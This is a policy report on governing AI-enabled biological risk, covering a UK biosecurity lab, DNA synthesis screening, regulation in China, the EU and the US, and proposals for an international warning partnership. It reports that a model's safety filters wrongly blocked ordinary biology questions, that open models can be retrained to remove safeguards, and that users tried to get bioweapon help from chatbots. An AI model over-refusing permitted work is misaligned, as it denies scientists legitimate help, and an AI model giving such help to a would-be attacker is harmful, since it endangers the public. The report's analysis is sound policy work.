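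It will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee, which the government has not yet described in detail. Its partners will include the national agencies for public health, animal and plant health, and defence science. Another £65 million will pay for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

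The companies have promised up to £200 million more. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits. Both will also give the lab trusted access to models, and Anthropic will add technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research but says only that it "will look to provide" access to its models. Basecamp Research, a British company, will supply biological AI models.

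The lab has less than £300 million to spend, because credits pay only for the use of a company's own models. The lab cannot use them to hire a virologist or buy a sequencing machine. The company also sets the price of using its models, and providing that use probably costs it less than the stated value.

The arrangement also gives the companies influence. They could withdraw access after a critical report, and the lab's scientists may build tools that depend on models they could lose. The lab will help the medicines regulator decide how to regulate AI-designed drugs, although OpenAI and Anthropic want drug companies as customers. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Reid, 2026) reports that Britain hopes to act as an "honest broker" on AI. Other governments may trust it less if its laboratory depends on two American companies. Reid also quotes praise for the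 lab from Matt Clifford, who works for Anthropic and used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. That is not improper, but it shows that the government and the companies draw on a small group of people.

The case for accepting the companies' help is still strong. A British laboratory could not build a comparable model for £100 million, and the companies' public models might refuse to answer its questions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safety filters blocked many ordinary biology questions. An update in August cut those mistaken refusals by about 85%, but the company did not begin to widen access for vetted life scientists until September. Scientists who study dangerous pathogens would constantly run into such filters, which only the developer can remove.

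Open-weight models offer a partial alternative. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that they were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed models. That delay would be acceptable for much vaccine research, but it would be a bigger problem if the lab wanted to know what an attacker could do with the newest models.

The lab should take the access and negotiate the terms carefully. It needs a contract that guarantees access for several years and lets it publish without a company's approval. It should also spend some of its public money on models it can run itself. The companies want to be seen helping, which gives the government a good bargaining position. Scientists who care about the lab's independence should raise these points while the government is still choosing the advisory committee.

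### What voluntary promises have changed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Compliance has been uneven. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta, one of the signatories, released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own framework. Mistral, another signatory, had published only a framework for moderating what users type in.

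The companies' promises to write frameworks may have mattered more as a model for legislators. California now requires the largest developers to publish very similar frameworks, and companies that have already promised to write one would find it hard to argue that the requirement is too burdensome.

Later summits achieved less for biosecurity. The Paris declaration of February 2025 had 64 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. It endorsed open-source AI without addressing the particular risks of the most advanced models. Before India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, NTI's *Risky Business* argued that biological risks should be on the agenda. No company or government seems to have made a firm commitment on biological models as a result.

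The Frontier Model Forum has achieved more. It helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues, which gave governments better evidence than any summit declaration has. Its members have also agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. This sharing could form part of the warning system that RAND wants, but it would not cover DNA orders because the DNA suppliers are not members.

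NTI's AIxBio Global Forum brings developers, scientists and officials together to discuss safeguards for AI in biology. The forum cannot impose rules on them, and it is hard to name a rule that exists because of it. IBBIS is the best evidence that such meetings can produce practical results, since it grew out of earlier NTI discussions and now has software that suppliers use.

A forum of this kind could usefully take up watermarking next. Hindustan Times reported that Google DeepMind has introduced SynthID Bio, an early system that hides a mark in the sequence of an AI-designed protein. The mark could help a supplier recognise a design that resembles nothing on its lists. But this will work only if many design tools add a mark and suppliers know how to look for it. Even then, an attacker would choose a tool that leaves it out.

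The AI companies no longer think voluntary screening of DNA orders is enough. Their leaders signed GEN's June 2026 *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, which asks for a law requiring screening.

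## Do rules made in Brussels or Washington reach developers elsewhere?

A rule reaches people abroad when they want something the rule-maker controls, such as access to customers or grants, or when their own government adopts a similar rule. If Congress made DNA screening compulsory, for example, a German supplier would have to screen its American orders, but an Indian company that sold only within India could ignore the law. DNA synthesis companies are fairly easy to reach because they need customers. But many developers of biological AI models are university groups that give their work away, so a foreign regulator has little to withhold from them.

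### Who builds the models and who makes the DNA

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have ranked biological AI tools by how much they could help someone cause harm. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The researchers defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and the prediction of pathogens' properties, and found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. They selected 57 of the most advanced, from 24 countries, and scored each for its potential for misuse, maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they should be reviewed case by case.

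The finding that 61.5% of the most worrying tools are fully open-source therefore seems to mean eight of 13. It is still a useful warning, but one more closed tool would have changed the figure by several percentage points. The index also does not show that any of the 13 would work for an attacker. Zakaria presents the index as a way to decide which tools need proper testing.

Epoch AI counted newer models but did not rank them by danger. Its staff searched academic databases for models released since September 2024, used language models to sort about 34,000 results, and identified 1,196 models. They reviewed 72 of the most notable by hand. Most of the models came from the United States and China, with far fewer from the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Universities built the great majority, but companies built a much larger share of the notable ones. Epoch AI knows the location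 and developer of only about 72% of the models and has little information about what drug companies build privately.

Only about 23% of the models in Epoch AI's database have open weights. But 46% come with their training data and 28% with their training code, so a competent group could rebuild some of the models whose weights are private. Only 3.8% are available solely through a service that the developer controls.

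Rebuilding a model is often cheap. Epoch AI found compute figures for a small share of the models it studied, ranging from 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a day on one graphics processor, to 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs millions of dollars. Even the largest biological training runs used about a hundredth of the compute of a leading chatbot. Epoch AI thinks the supply of good data limits progress more than compute does, and GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* expresses doubt that compute thresholds can identify the dangerous tools. Chip export restrictions can slow down a foreign chatbot company but would hardly affect most developers of protein models.

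DNA synthesis is more concentrated. In 2009, Blue Heron, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies said in a joint announcement that they had about 80% of world capacity. GENEART was German, and GenScript makes much of its DNA in China. *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (Weiwen Zhang, 2025) puts the world market at 7.16 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in 2023 and the Chinese market at 0.9 billion yuan, or roughly 13%. These figures measure market value, so if Chinese suppliers charge less, China's share of the DNA itself is larger.

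### Four ways a rule can cross a border

Governments with large markets can set terms for the foreign companies that sell there. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect, because companies around the world have adopted EU rules on subjects such as chemicals and privacy. Such a rule also changes what a company does at home only if the company values the foreign market more than it dislikes the rule, and finds it cheaper to use one procedure for all its customers than to run two.

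Synthesis companies often meet the first condition but not the second. A survey of the Chinese industry that ended in March 2025, reported by Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, found that suppliers applied high standards to international orders and low standards to domestic ones. Foreign rules and customers may have caused the difference, although China's own export controls could explain part of it. Either way, the stricter procedure did not spread to domestic orders, so an attacker ordering from these suppliers within China would have faced weaker checks than one ordering from abroad.

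Market access works better for chatbots, because the large companies usually release one model worldwide, so a company that fixes a weakness for the EU is likely to fix it elsewhere too. It could also work for the larger versions of ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale offers commercially in Europe. It would fail for a university group in Seoul or São Paulo that posts its model for free, because the group has no European sales to lose and the EU's AI Act covers only models supplied commercially.

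Funders can set conditions on research in places where they have no legal authority. Under the US screening policy of November 2026, a laboratory in Nairobi that works on an American university's grant would have to buy from certified suppliers, and its usual supplier would need certification to keep the order. Such conditions work only if the laboratory cannot easily replace the money and the funder checks that it complies.

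A funder could attach conditions to grants for biological models in the same way. Of the models whose organisations Epoch AI could identify, 29% involved more than one country, so a condition on one partner's grant would often affect the others. But the United States has largely given up this influence over Chinese laboratories, because its July 2026 research policy bars funding for life-sciences work in countries of concern.

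Large buyers can also impose rules through their contracts. In August 2022 California passed a law that required one of its public university systems, and asked the other, to write guidance on buying synthetic DNA. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Nucleic Acid Synthesis Policies*, the University of California's guidance tells buyers to check that suppliers meet the criteria of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium or offer equivalent protection. The two systems share a list of suppliers that meet those criteria, and a company can submit a form to show that it does. A multinational drug company could set similar purchasing rules for its laboratories in every country.

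This method depends on buyers checking what suppliers tell them. California's version relies mainly on suppliers' own statements, and Jason Gammack criticises the consortium's voluntary arrangement as "largely an honor system". Purchasing would also have little effect on biological models, because users can download free models without signing a supply contract. A drug company that licenses a commercial model could ask for evidence of safety testing, but it would have few models to choose from. Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of the models in its database, and most of the models with assessments were leading chatbots.

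Only the last route, copying by another legislature, can reach a company with no foreign customers, funders or partners. Copying works best when a country has the same problem, a text that is easy to adapt, and officials who can enforce it. DNA screening meets these conditions fairly well. The United Kingdom issued its own guidance in October 2024, and the Johns Hopkins Center reports that New Zealand is considering a law for suppliers and equipment makers. South Korea planned to bring a synthetic biology law into force in April 2026, according to BioWorld (2026). Its stated purpose includes encouraging innovation, and it may do little about screening.

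Hopkins expects EU rules on biological AI to influence other countries, as the EU's privacy law did, and says the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the United Arab Emirates might copy them. This is plausible, but the EU has no clear rule on such models yet, so a country that copied the AI Act today would probably lack one too. That gives campaigners abroad a reason to care about the wording of the Commission's guidelines.

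### What a government can still control after release

Most laws apply to people and companies in a particular place, but when a developer posts a model's weights, users in other countries can download them within hours. A later order to remove the model affects only the copies that the developer or a cooperative website still holds. Özcan and colleagues add that users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards at little cost, and that ordinary users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model. Licence terms also give developers little control. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese users allegedly adapted its models for military purposes.

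One release can affect many later models. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's database started from an existing model, and 58 of them used some version of ESM-2, an open family of protein models. A rule on releasing such a base model could therefore influence dozens of projects the regulator would never hear about. After release, the regulator would have to find each project separately.

The developer can still test the model, leave out dangerous training data or delay publication before that point. Few developers of biological models do any of this. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 1.4% of models other than leading chatbots, or fewer than 20 models. Most of these used safety techniques after the main training, and about a third had filtered the training data. Only 6% filtered requests or results during use, and that method fails once users can run a copy on their own computers.

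Controls outside the model can still work after its release because they don't require anyone to trace downloads. These controls include synthesis screening, limits on new pathogen data, criminal laws against weapons work and conditions on experiments.

Screening depends on people buying DNA from somebody else. NTI (2023) found that nearly all synthetic DNA came from central suppliers that screened their customers and orders, but warned that benchtop machines could change this. It probably overstated how much smaller suppliers screen, since few of them advertise any screening today. Still, a country can supervise a few hundred companies and machine makers more easily than everyone who has downloaded a protein model.

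### What China requires

China matters more than any other country outside the EU and the United States, because it builds many biological models and has a large synthesis industry. Its Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021 and covers biotechnology research, laboratories, epidemics and human genetic material. The law, in a translation published by the US health agency NIAID (*Biosecurity Law*), forbids any organisation or individual to endanger biosecurity. Organisations must get approval for high-risk biotechnology research or register it, depending on the category, regardless of who funds it. Offenders can go to prison or face penalties of up to 10 million yuan (then about $1.5 million), as Linda Lew reported in the South China Morning Post.

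In China, several ministries, including those for health, agriculture, and science and technology, share enforcement of the law under a national coordinating body. The Asia Centre for Health Security's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026) lists consistency between ministries as an area that still needs work. The United States has a similar problem of scattered responsibility, but the Chinese law covers private laboratories that US grant conditions don't cover.

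China does not appear to require all its suppliers to screen DNA orders to a common standard. The companies in Weiwen Zhang's survey used different software and different minimum sequence lengths, with some using 50 nucleotides and others 200. Some updated their databases only once a year, and many relied too heavily on the customer's identity. Profit margins were very low, and the industry worried about the cost of compulsory screening.

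Chinese researchers know the American system well. In *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening* (2025), Wang, Sun and Zhang trace it from early US government studies to the current mix of voluntary practice and funding conditions. They argue that regulators need something better than fixed lists because AI and gene synthesis are producing new genes and microbes that are hard to classify. Zhang also presented the industry survey, so the two sources are not independent. Still, the paper suggests that an idea from Washington can enter Chinese policy through Chinese scientists, which is probably easier for Beijing to accept than a foreign demand.

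China also strictly controls some biological data, though for other reasons. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data* describes draft rules that would require scientists to name the foreign recipient when they apply to send human genetic information abroad, and to deposit the information in a national centre before publishing it abroad. These rules keep Chinese people's data in the country and don't specifically address viruses, but they show that the state has the offices and procedures to control access to pathogen data if it decides that is needed.

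Chinese AI rules range from binding regulations to voluntary standards, according to Kwan Yee Ng's *AI Policy in China*. The main binding text is a set of 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China enforces with other ministries. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures apply to open and closed models but focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, so a protein model that scientists use only inside a laboratory is probably exempt.

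In China, biological risk appears mainly in voluntary texts. In September 2025 TC260, China's most influential AI standards body, published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which added the misuse of AI for biological and other weapons and discussed open-source models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A third version followed a year later. That same month, the newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to the risks of AI in biology, and that the developer of GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese model, had released it in stages.

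Official attention is uneven, however. An earlier government white paper discussed how AI could affect chemical risks but did not mention AI in its section on biology. AI Safety in China suggests the government may just have wanted to advertise China's work on chemical safety, since other official texts do mention biology.

| Subject | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky laboratory research | National law, public and private | Mostly left to member states | Mainly conditions on federal money |
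| DNA screening | No common standard in the 2025 survey | Compulsory if the Biotech Act passes | Compulsory for federally funded buyers |
| Large chatbots | Binding rules, mostly on content | Binding duties that include biological risk | State laws and voluntary federal testing |
| Biological AI models | Voluntary guidance | Mostly outside the AI Act | No general duty on developers |

The EU, the United States and international bodies do not impose binding safety duties on most developers of biological models. Developers therefore have no reason to move to avoid regulation, and the first government to impose such duties could not claim to be only catching up with its competitors.

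### Do strict rules drive work abroad?

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In biology, the argument is that scientists and companies will move to countries with fewer rules, so the strict country will lose the medicines and jobs while the dangerous models are built elsewhere anyway. China, Britain and dozens of other countries already have people who can build such models.

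The data on cost and geography support part of this argument. Most biological models are small, and a group that cannot train one in Boston can rent computers elsewhere or leave the work to a foreign partner. Suppliers that screen, such as Gammack's company, can lose orders to competitors that don't. These facts show that work could move, but no biological AI developer seems to have left a country because of biosecurity rules, perhaps because there have been so few of them.

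Companies' warnings that they might leave a market are weak evidence that they will. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive suggested that the company might leave the EU if its rules proved too strict, but two years later OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, takes the opposing view in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), arguing that a country does not become safer by dropping safety rules to win a race. He argues that any lead will be short because AI capabilities spread quickly, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules often help innovation, and that a country that removes DNA screening and model testing makes biological weapons easier for everyone to build, including its enemies.

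Abiri's evidence on short leads concerns AI in general, but it probably applies even more to biological models, since so many are free to download. His evidence on innovation fits biology less well. It comes partly from environmental rules, which one review he cites found generally had small effects on competitiveness. A factory is expensive to move, whereas a research group can train a protein model on rented computers in another country. Synthesis companies are more like factories, because they have equipment and trained staff.

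Abiri also predicts that advanced AI will guide even modestly funded groups through making a weapon. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices on its main measure. This part of his case therefore rests on a forecast about later models, which the trial does not refute.

Abiri's argument is stronger for DNA screening. A law can apply to every sale in a country wherever the seller is based, as the Senate's screening bill would, so a supplier that keeps selling in that country can't avoid the law by moving abroad. The cost also seems modest. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, though any such estimate depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of an attack.

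The concern that rules will drive work abroad is more serious for open biological models. If one country banned the release of a useful model and a foreign university published an equivalent, the ban would restrict the first country's scientists but barely hinder an attacker. This is a good argument against broad bans by one government, but a much weaker one against testing the few models that look most dangerous. Such testing would leave most scientists alone and could produce information that other governments also need. The Belfer Center takes a middle position. It wants the United States to keep its lead, set safeguards at home first, and then spread them through standards and treaties.

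Better data could settle some of this dispute. RAND is developing an observatory that will track new biological tools continuously and identify where the riskiest ones cluster. Researchers could compare where such tools came from before and after a government introduced a rule, provided they started collecting the data before the rule took effect.

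## Should governments create a new international partnership for biological AI?

Several groups of scientists and security experts want governments to cooperate on the biological risks of AI, but hardly any ask for a new organisation. Existing bodies could do most of what these groups propose. The exception is passing warnings quickly between AI companies, DNA suppliers and governments in different countries, which nobody seems to do systematically. A small partnership might be worth creating just to do this.

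### Who has proposed what

The best-known proposal comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists that Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started in 2023. Participants signed a statement at the fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR, the university institute that Zhang founded, published the full text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories urge states to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, and say the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

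Other proposals come from unofficial talks between the United States and China, which diplomats call Track II. After one round, NTI signed a joint statement with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. The recommendations that INHR took to Geneva came from another dialogue, which includes retired generals and deals mainly with military AI. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Jack Goldsmith of the University of Technology Sydney makes his own case for cooperation on open models, arguing that they belong to no state and endanger all of them.

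Common rules for screening synthetic DNA have the widest support. The London signatories want governments to coordinate on compulsory screening as an immediate priority. NTI and its Chinese partner want checks on both orders and customers, in line with each country's laws. Goldsmith would set minimum screening rules among American allies and invite China to join. He warns that someone could now send an agent like smallpox to laboratories in allied countries for development. He probably overstates the gap, because the large suppliers screen for the best-known viruses, but the earlier test with fragments of the 1918 influenza genome suggests he is right to worry.

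INHR wants governments to set up permanent international sharing of threat information, mainly to support counter-terrorism, and to name one office each as the contact for other governments. Goldsmith wants an American intelligence service for biological threats that would watch open-source and dark-web forums for people building dangerous models. He thinks it should be free to exchange findings with China. Both the monitoring and the exchange would be harder than he suggests, because developers often use pseudonyms, a model meant for vaccines can look much like one meant for harm, and an agency that hands over a lead may reveal how it got it.

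Proposals differ on who should do the testing. NTI and its partner favour joint international assessments of new risks. The London signatories want each leading country to build its own testing capacity. They also want authorities to have early access to the most worrying models, and levels of oversight like those for laboratories. Either approach needs agreement on what to measure, which two governments could reach without showing each other a model. Chan and colleagues observe that developers and policymakers have set no clear, consistent boundaries around the most dangerous abilities, and they warn against directly comparing results from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work.

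The London signatories also support managed access, which would limit the most dangerous AI capabilities and datasets to people such as researchers at vetted institutions until better defences exist. For open-weight models, they recommend removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, though they accept that this would only slow its spread. A partnership could add mutual recognition, so that a virologist vetted by Kenyan officials could use a controlled American archive without being vetted again. None of these groups explains how mutual recognition would work.

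Plans for responding to an incident are the least developed. AI in biology has no deadlines for reporting incidents and no standard scale for their severity. Mengesha suggests borrowing from fields with more experience. The World Health Organization's health regulations set deadlines for countries to report certain outbreaks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for the severity of nuclear accidents. Imperial College London's *Biosecurity in the Age of Engineering Biology* announced a roundtable on an "AI-driven biosecurity response system" at the 2026 UN General Assembly, with AI laboratories, funders and defence officials among the participants.

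These groups overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio helped found the London series and also signed NTI's *Statement on biosecurity risks*, which calls for governments, companies and scientists to develop safeguards together. IBBIS, the DNA screening organisation that NTI started, endorsed INHR's recommendations. A government that wanted to create a partnership would have to work out for itself who should join, what it would cost and who would run it.

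### What the US–China dialogue has produced

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to reopen talks on AI safety, but they do not appear to have announced anything on biology. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former officials thought the talks would give Washington useful knowledge of China's advances and weaknesses.

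Before the next summit, in Washington in September, US officials proposed a way for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The two governments' accounts then recorded promises to set up a channel for AI incidents and start a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

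Neither promise includes enforcement or verification. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that made rivals less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The comparison suits biology because, if an unusual virus appeared near a laboratory that uses AI, both governments would want a quick way to ask what had happened, even if neither fully believed the answer.

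Biology was a possible topic for the next summit, in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* listed AI help with building bioweapons among the shared risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which could easily include biological tests.

The public results were vaguer. On 19 November President Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* reported that President Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that AI should never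 take major military action on its own, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

Rivalry limits what the dialogue can do. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Trump administration moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely, Mint reported. Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told WFTV that trust is very low and that neither country has much reason to restrict itself if it doubts the other will. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

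The incident channel is still the most promising part for biosecurity, because its details seem to be open. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. Biosecurity groups could propose that the definition include credible evidence of someone using AI to obtain or design a dangerous pathogen. They already have a route into the discussion through a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, in which R. David Edelman has taken part for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he and Ryan Hass discuss the two countries' shared concern about biological risks.

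### Three possible designs

A partnership could be a small group of capable states, a channel between the US and Chinese governments, or a broad body with its own staff. A hypothetical case shows how differently these would work. A chatbot company in California closes the account of a user who has repeatedly asked for help with a dangerous virus. A week later, a DNA supplier in Germany receives a suspicious order from someone who may be the same person, but neither company knows what the other has seen.

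The small group could consist of the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and a few other governments with skilled AI testers or large DNA suppliers. Members would sign a short political declaration rather than a treaty, promise to pass on any credible warning within 24 hours, and act on warnings under their own laws. The California company would alert a single American office, which would send its partners the details needed to identify the customer and a rating of how serious the case seemed. German officials could then ask suppliers to hold any matching order while they checked it.

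Each member would pay its own staff and share the cost of a coordinating unit of perhaps ten people. The unit would pass on alerts but not store model files, test questions or pathogen data, so officials who needed technical detail would have to ask the country that issued the alert. Companies could send and receive warnings but could not vote, because a developer should not help decide whether its own product caused an incident. Biologists with security clearance would review the alerts, since many requests that look worrying will turn out to be vaccine research.

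This group could start quickly, but it would need substantial legal work first. Privacy law limits when a company may give a customer's details to a foreign government, and a false alarm could damage an innocent scientist's career. Members would need a rule for deleting mistaken alerts and a way for scientists to challenge an alert. If the developer agreed, members could also run joint tests by giving several institutes access to the same model and comparing the results.

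A US–China channel would be much more modest. Each government would name an office with someone always on duty, and both could use existing staff and money. Several Chinese ministries share responsibility for biosecurity, so choosing China's office might be the hardest step. The offices could only notify each other and ask questions. If a customer tried to misuse an AI model, the American office might tell Beijing about the attempt, say that it did not suspect the Chinese government, and suggest that Chinese suppliers look out for a certain kind of order. It probably would not give the customer's name.

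The United States and China would each assume that the other kept everything it received, so they would leave secrets out. Scientists and companies would have no formal place in the channel, but they could prepare for it in unofficial talks, for example by drafting a standard incident form and testing it on invented cases. This work would be cheap, and it would show whether American and Chinese officials understood the form's wording in the same way.

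The broad body would admit any government that accepted its principles, perhaps 60 or more. It would write model laws on DNA screening, train officials and publish reviews of members' safeguards. It could not inspect a company or block a model. A secretariat of about 30 people would be much larger than that of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has a staff of four. Voluntary contributions would be easier to arrange than compulsory dues, but would give the largest donors more influence.

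Such a body could do little to help the German supplier on the day of the order. It should not hold sensitive information about individuals, because dozens of governments could ask to see it. It would be more useful beforehand, by helping a country with no screening law to write one and to train the police who would receive the reports. Scientists and companies could sit on its expert committees after declaring their interests, but governments would make the decisions.

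### What four earlier partnerships achieved

In June 2002 the G8 countries launched the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. They promised up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States, and spent it mainly in Russia. The money helped Russia dismantle old nuclear submarines and destroy its declared chemical weapons, a job it finished in September 2017. Russia dropped out after it annexed Crimea in 2014. The partnership, now led by the G7, still has about 30 members and also funds biosecurity.

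Donors to this partnership could measure progress by counting submarines and tonnes of poison, an advantage that a partnership for biological AI would lack. The nearest equivalent would be to pay for screening software and staff training at small DNA suppliers. Members could then count how many suppliers had passed an independent test, which is a much better target than a general promise to make AI safer.

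President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods. Eleven countries had agreed on its principles by September, and more than 100 have since endorsed them. The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or common budget. Members cooperate under their existing laws, such as those that let them search a ship in port.

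In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. Supporters often credit the Proliferation Security Initiative, but some officials have said the operation was separate, so it is hard to judge how much the initiative achieved. China never joined, partly because it doubted that the searches were legal. Still, the initiative shows that a group of countries can agree to cooperate within months if members need no new powers. A small group could do the same for DNA orders, but not for AI models, which people can send abroad electronically without going through customs.

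The Global Health Security Agenda began in February 2014 with about 30 countries, including China, and now has more than 70. It set targets for skills such as detecting outbreaks and running safe laboratories. It also had outside experts assess countries, and the World Health Organization based a voluntary review on this method, which more than 100 countries have completed. Governments learned where they were weak, but the scores did not predict well how countries would cope with COVID-19. A partnership on biological AI could use similar reviews if it also tested suppliers and emergency contacts in practice.

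The Global Health Security Agenda's biosafety and biosecurity group has begun to consider AI and other emerging technologies in its *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity*. The group reaches many countries that have no AI institute, so it would be a good place to train officials.

The Global Partnership on AI is a cautionary example for anyone planning another organisation. Canada and France proposed it in 2018, and it started in June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU. It had expert centres in Montreal and Paris and a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that already worked on AI policy. It published reports and ran pilot projects, but these seem to have led to few, if any, binding rules.

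In July 2024 members merged the partnership with the OECD's own AI work, creating a joint programme of 44 countries. The merger ended some of the duplication and preserved the partnership's network of experts. A new biological partnership would also risk being merged into another organisation if it mainly produced reports. To avoid that, it would need to do work that governments would miss if nobody did it.

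### Why create something new?

Supporters can point out that no intergovernmental body has both the AI testers and the biologists for this work. The Biological Weapons Convention has neither its own scientific committee nor a testing laboratory. The AI institutes' network has not centred its joint exercises on biology, and IBBIS works on DNA screening. NTI's AIxBio Global Forum covers both fields but cannot bind governments.

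Governments may not need another organisation to close this gap. A drug regulator and the police, for example, can deal with counterfeit medicines by agreeing to cooperate, without merging. A new partnership makes more sense for work that existing bodies cannot divide among themselves.

A new partnership might be useful for passing on warnings about misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic published its first documented cases of misuse that could support the development of a biological weapon. Google separately described a user who had tried to create a guide to making such a weapon. Nathan Paxton discusses both in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude gave the user information because the research was explicitly about weakening a pathogen, which has legitimate uses. Anthropic could not easily tell whether the same person had also asked another company's model or tried to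 buy DNA.

These cases also show why sharing every suspicious request would not help. Paxton observes that a biological tool reveals almost nothing about its user's intentions. Anthropic therefore also considered the user's institution, country and attempts to hide their identity. A central office would see more of the pattern, but it might also treat scientists from unfamiliar universities or unpopular countries as suspects. It would have to base each alert on several signs, and the members would need to measure how often the alerts were wrong.

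Speed is another argument for a small group. The Proliferation Security Initiative needed about four months to agree its principles, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention have spent years negotiating over a scientific committee. A small group could also agree in advance what each member would do about a new danger. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate negotiations, in which players who wanted to cooperate still contributed much less when they did not know how close they were to disaster. The results may not apply directly to governments, but officials who have agreed on a warning level beforehand will have less to argue about when a model reaches it.

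### Objections, and what would settle them

Many experts will see a new partnership as duplication, and they can cite the Global Partnership on AI as good evidence. Supporters can answer that no existing body connects warnings from chatbots with warnings from DNA suppliers across borders. Governments could settle this by asking the existing bodies to run an exercise based on the California and German companies. They would not need a new body if the warning reached the German supplier in time. If it got stuck between offices, they would know what a new body had to fix.

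Few people understand both virology and AI, and another organisation would compete for them. Those who work for governments already have models to test and rules to write. A partnership could save work if ten countries accepted one test of a model instead of each repeating it. There is a serious risk that it would waste work instead, because the London signatories prefer national testing and governments might still want their own results. Members should agree before the first joint test which results they will accept from one another, and should close the joint programme if they keep repeating each other's tests.

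Leaving out China would weaken a partnership on models, because Chinese groups build so many of them. It could also make China more suspicious. Paxton warns that suspicion in one area of a rivalry spreads to others, and that China might see exclusion from powerful AI as a threat. If a Western group secretly tested what AI could do with viruses, China might suspect a weapons programme. The group could reduce that suspicion by publishing its aims, its rules and the kinds of tests it runs, and by explaining them through the US–China channel.

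Full Chinese membership is realistic for screening standards but not for sharing intelligence. The joint statement by NTI and its Chinese partner already supports compulsory screening, and the United States and China could compare how well their suppliers performed without revealing secrets. A new partnership should consider whether each task would work without China. Warning a German supplier about a customer in California would, but a common screening rule that excluded China would leave a large gap.

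Poorer countries have a different complaint, that a club of rich states could write access rules that shut their scientists out of useful models and data. Some importing countries already say this about biological equipment. The London signatories want governments to give particular attention to regions where weak biosecurity creates a shared danger. That would require money as well as giving those regions a say in the rules. A fair offer would include free screening tools, training and a quick way for local researchers to get access. The founders should not expect poorer countries to adopt their rules if they will not pay for these measures.

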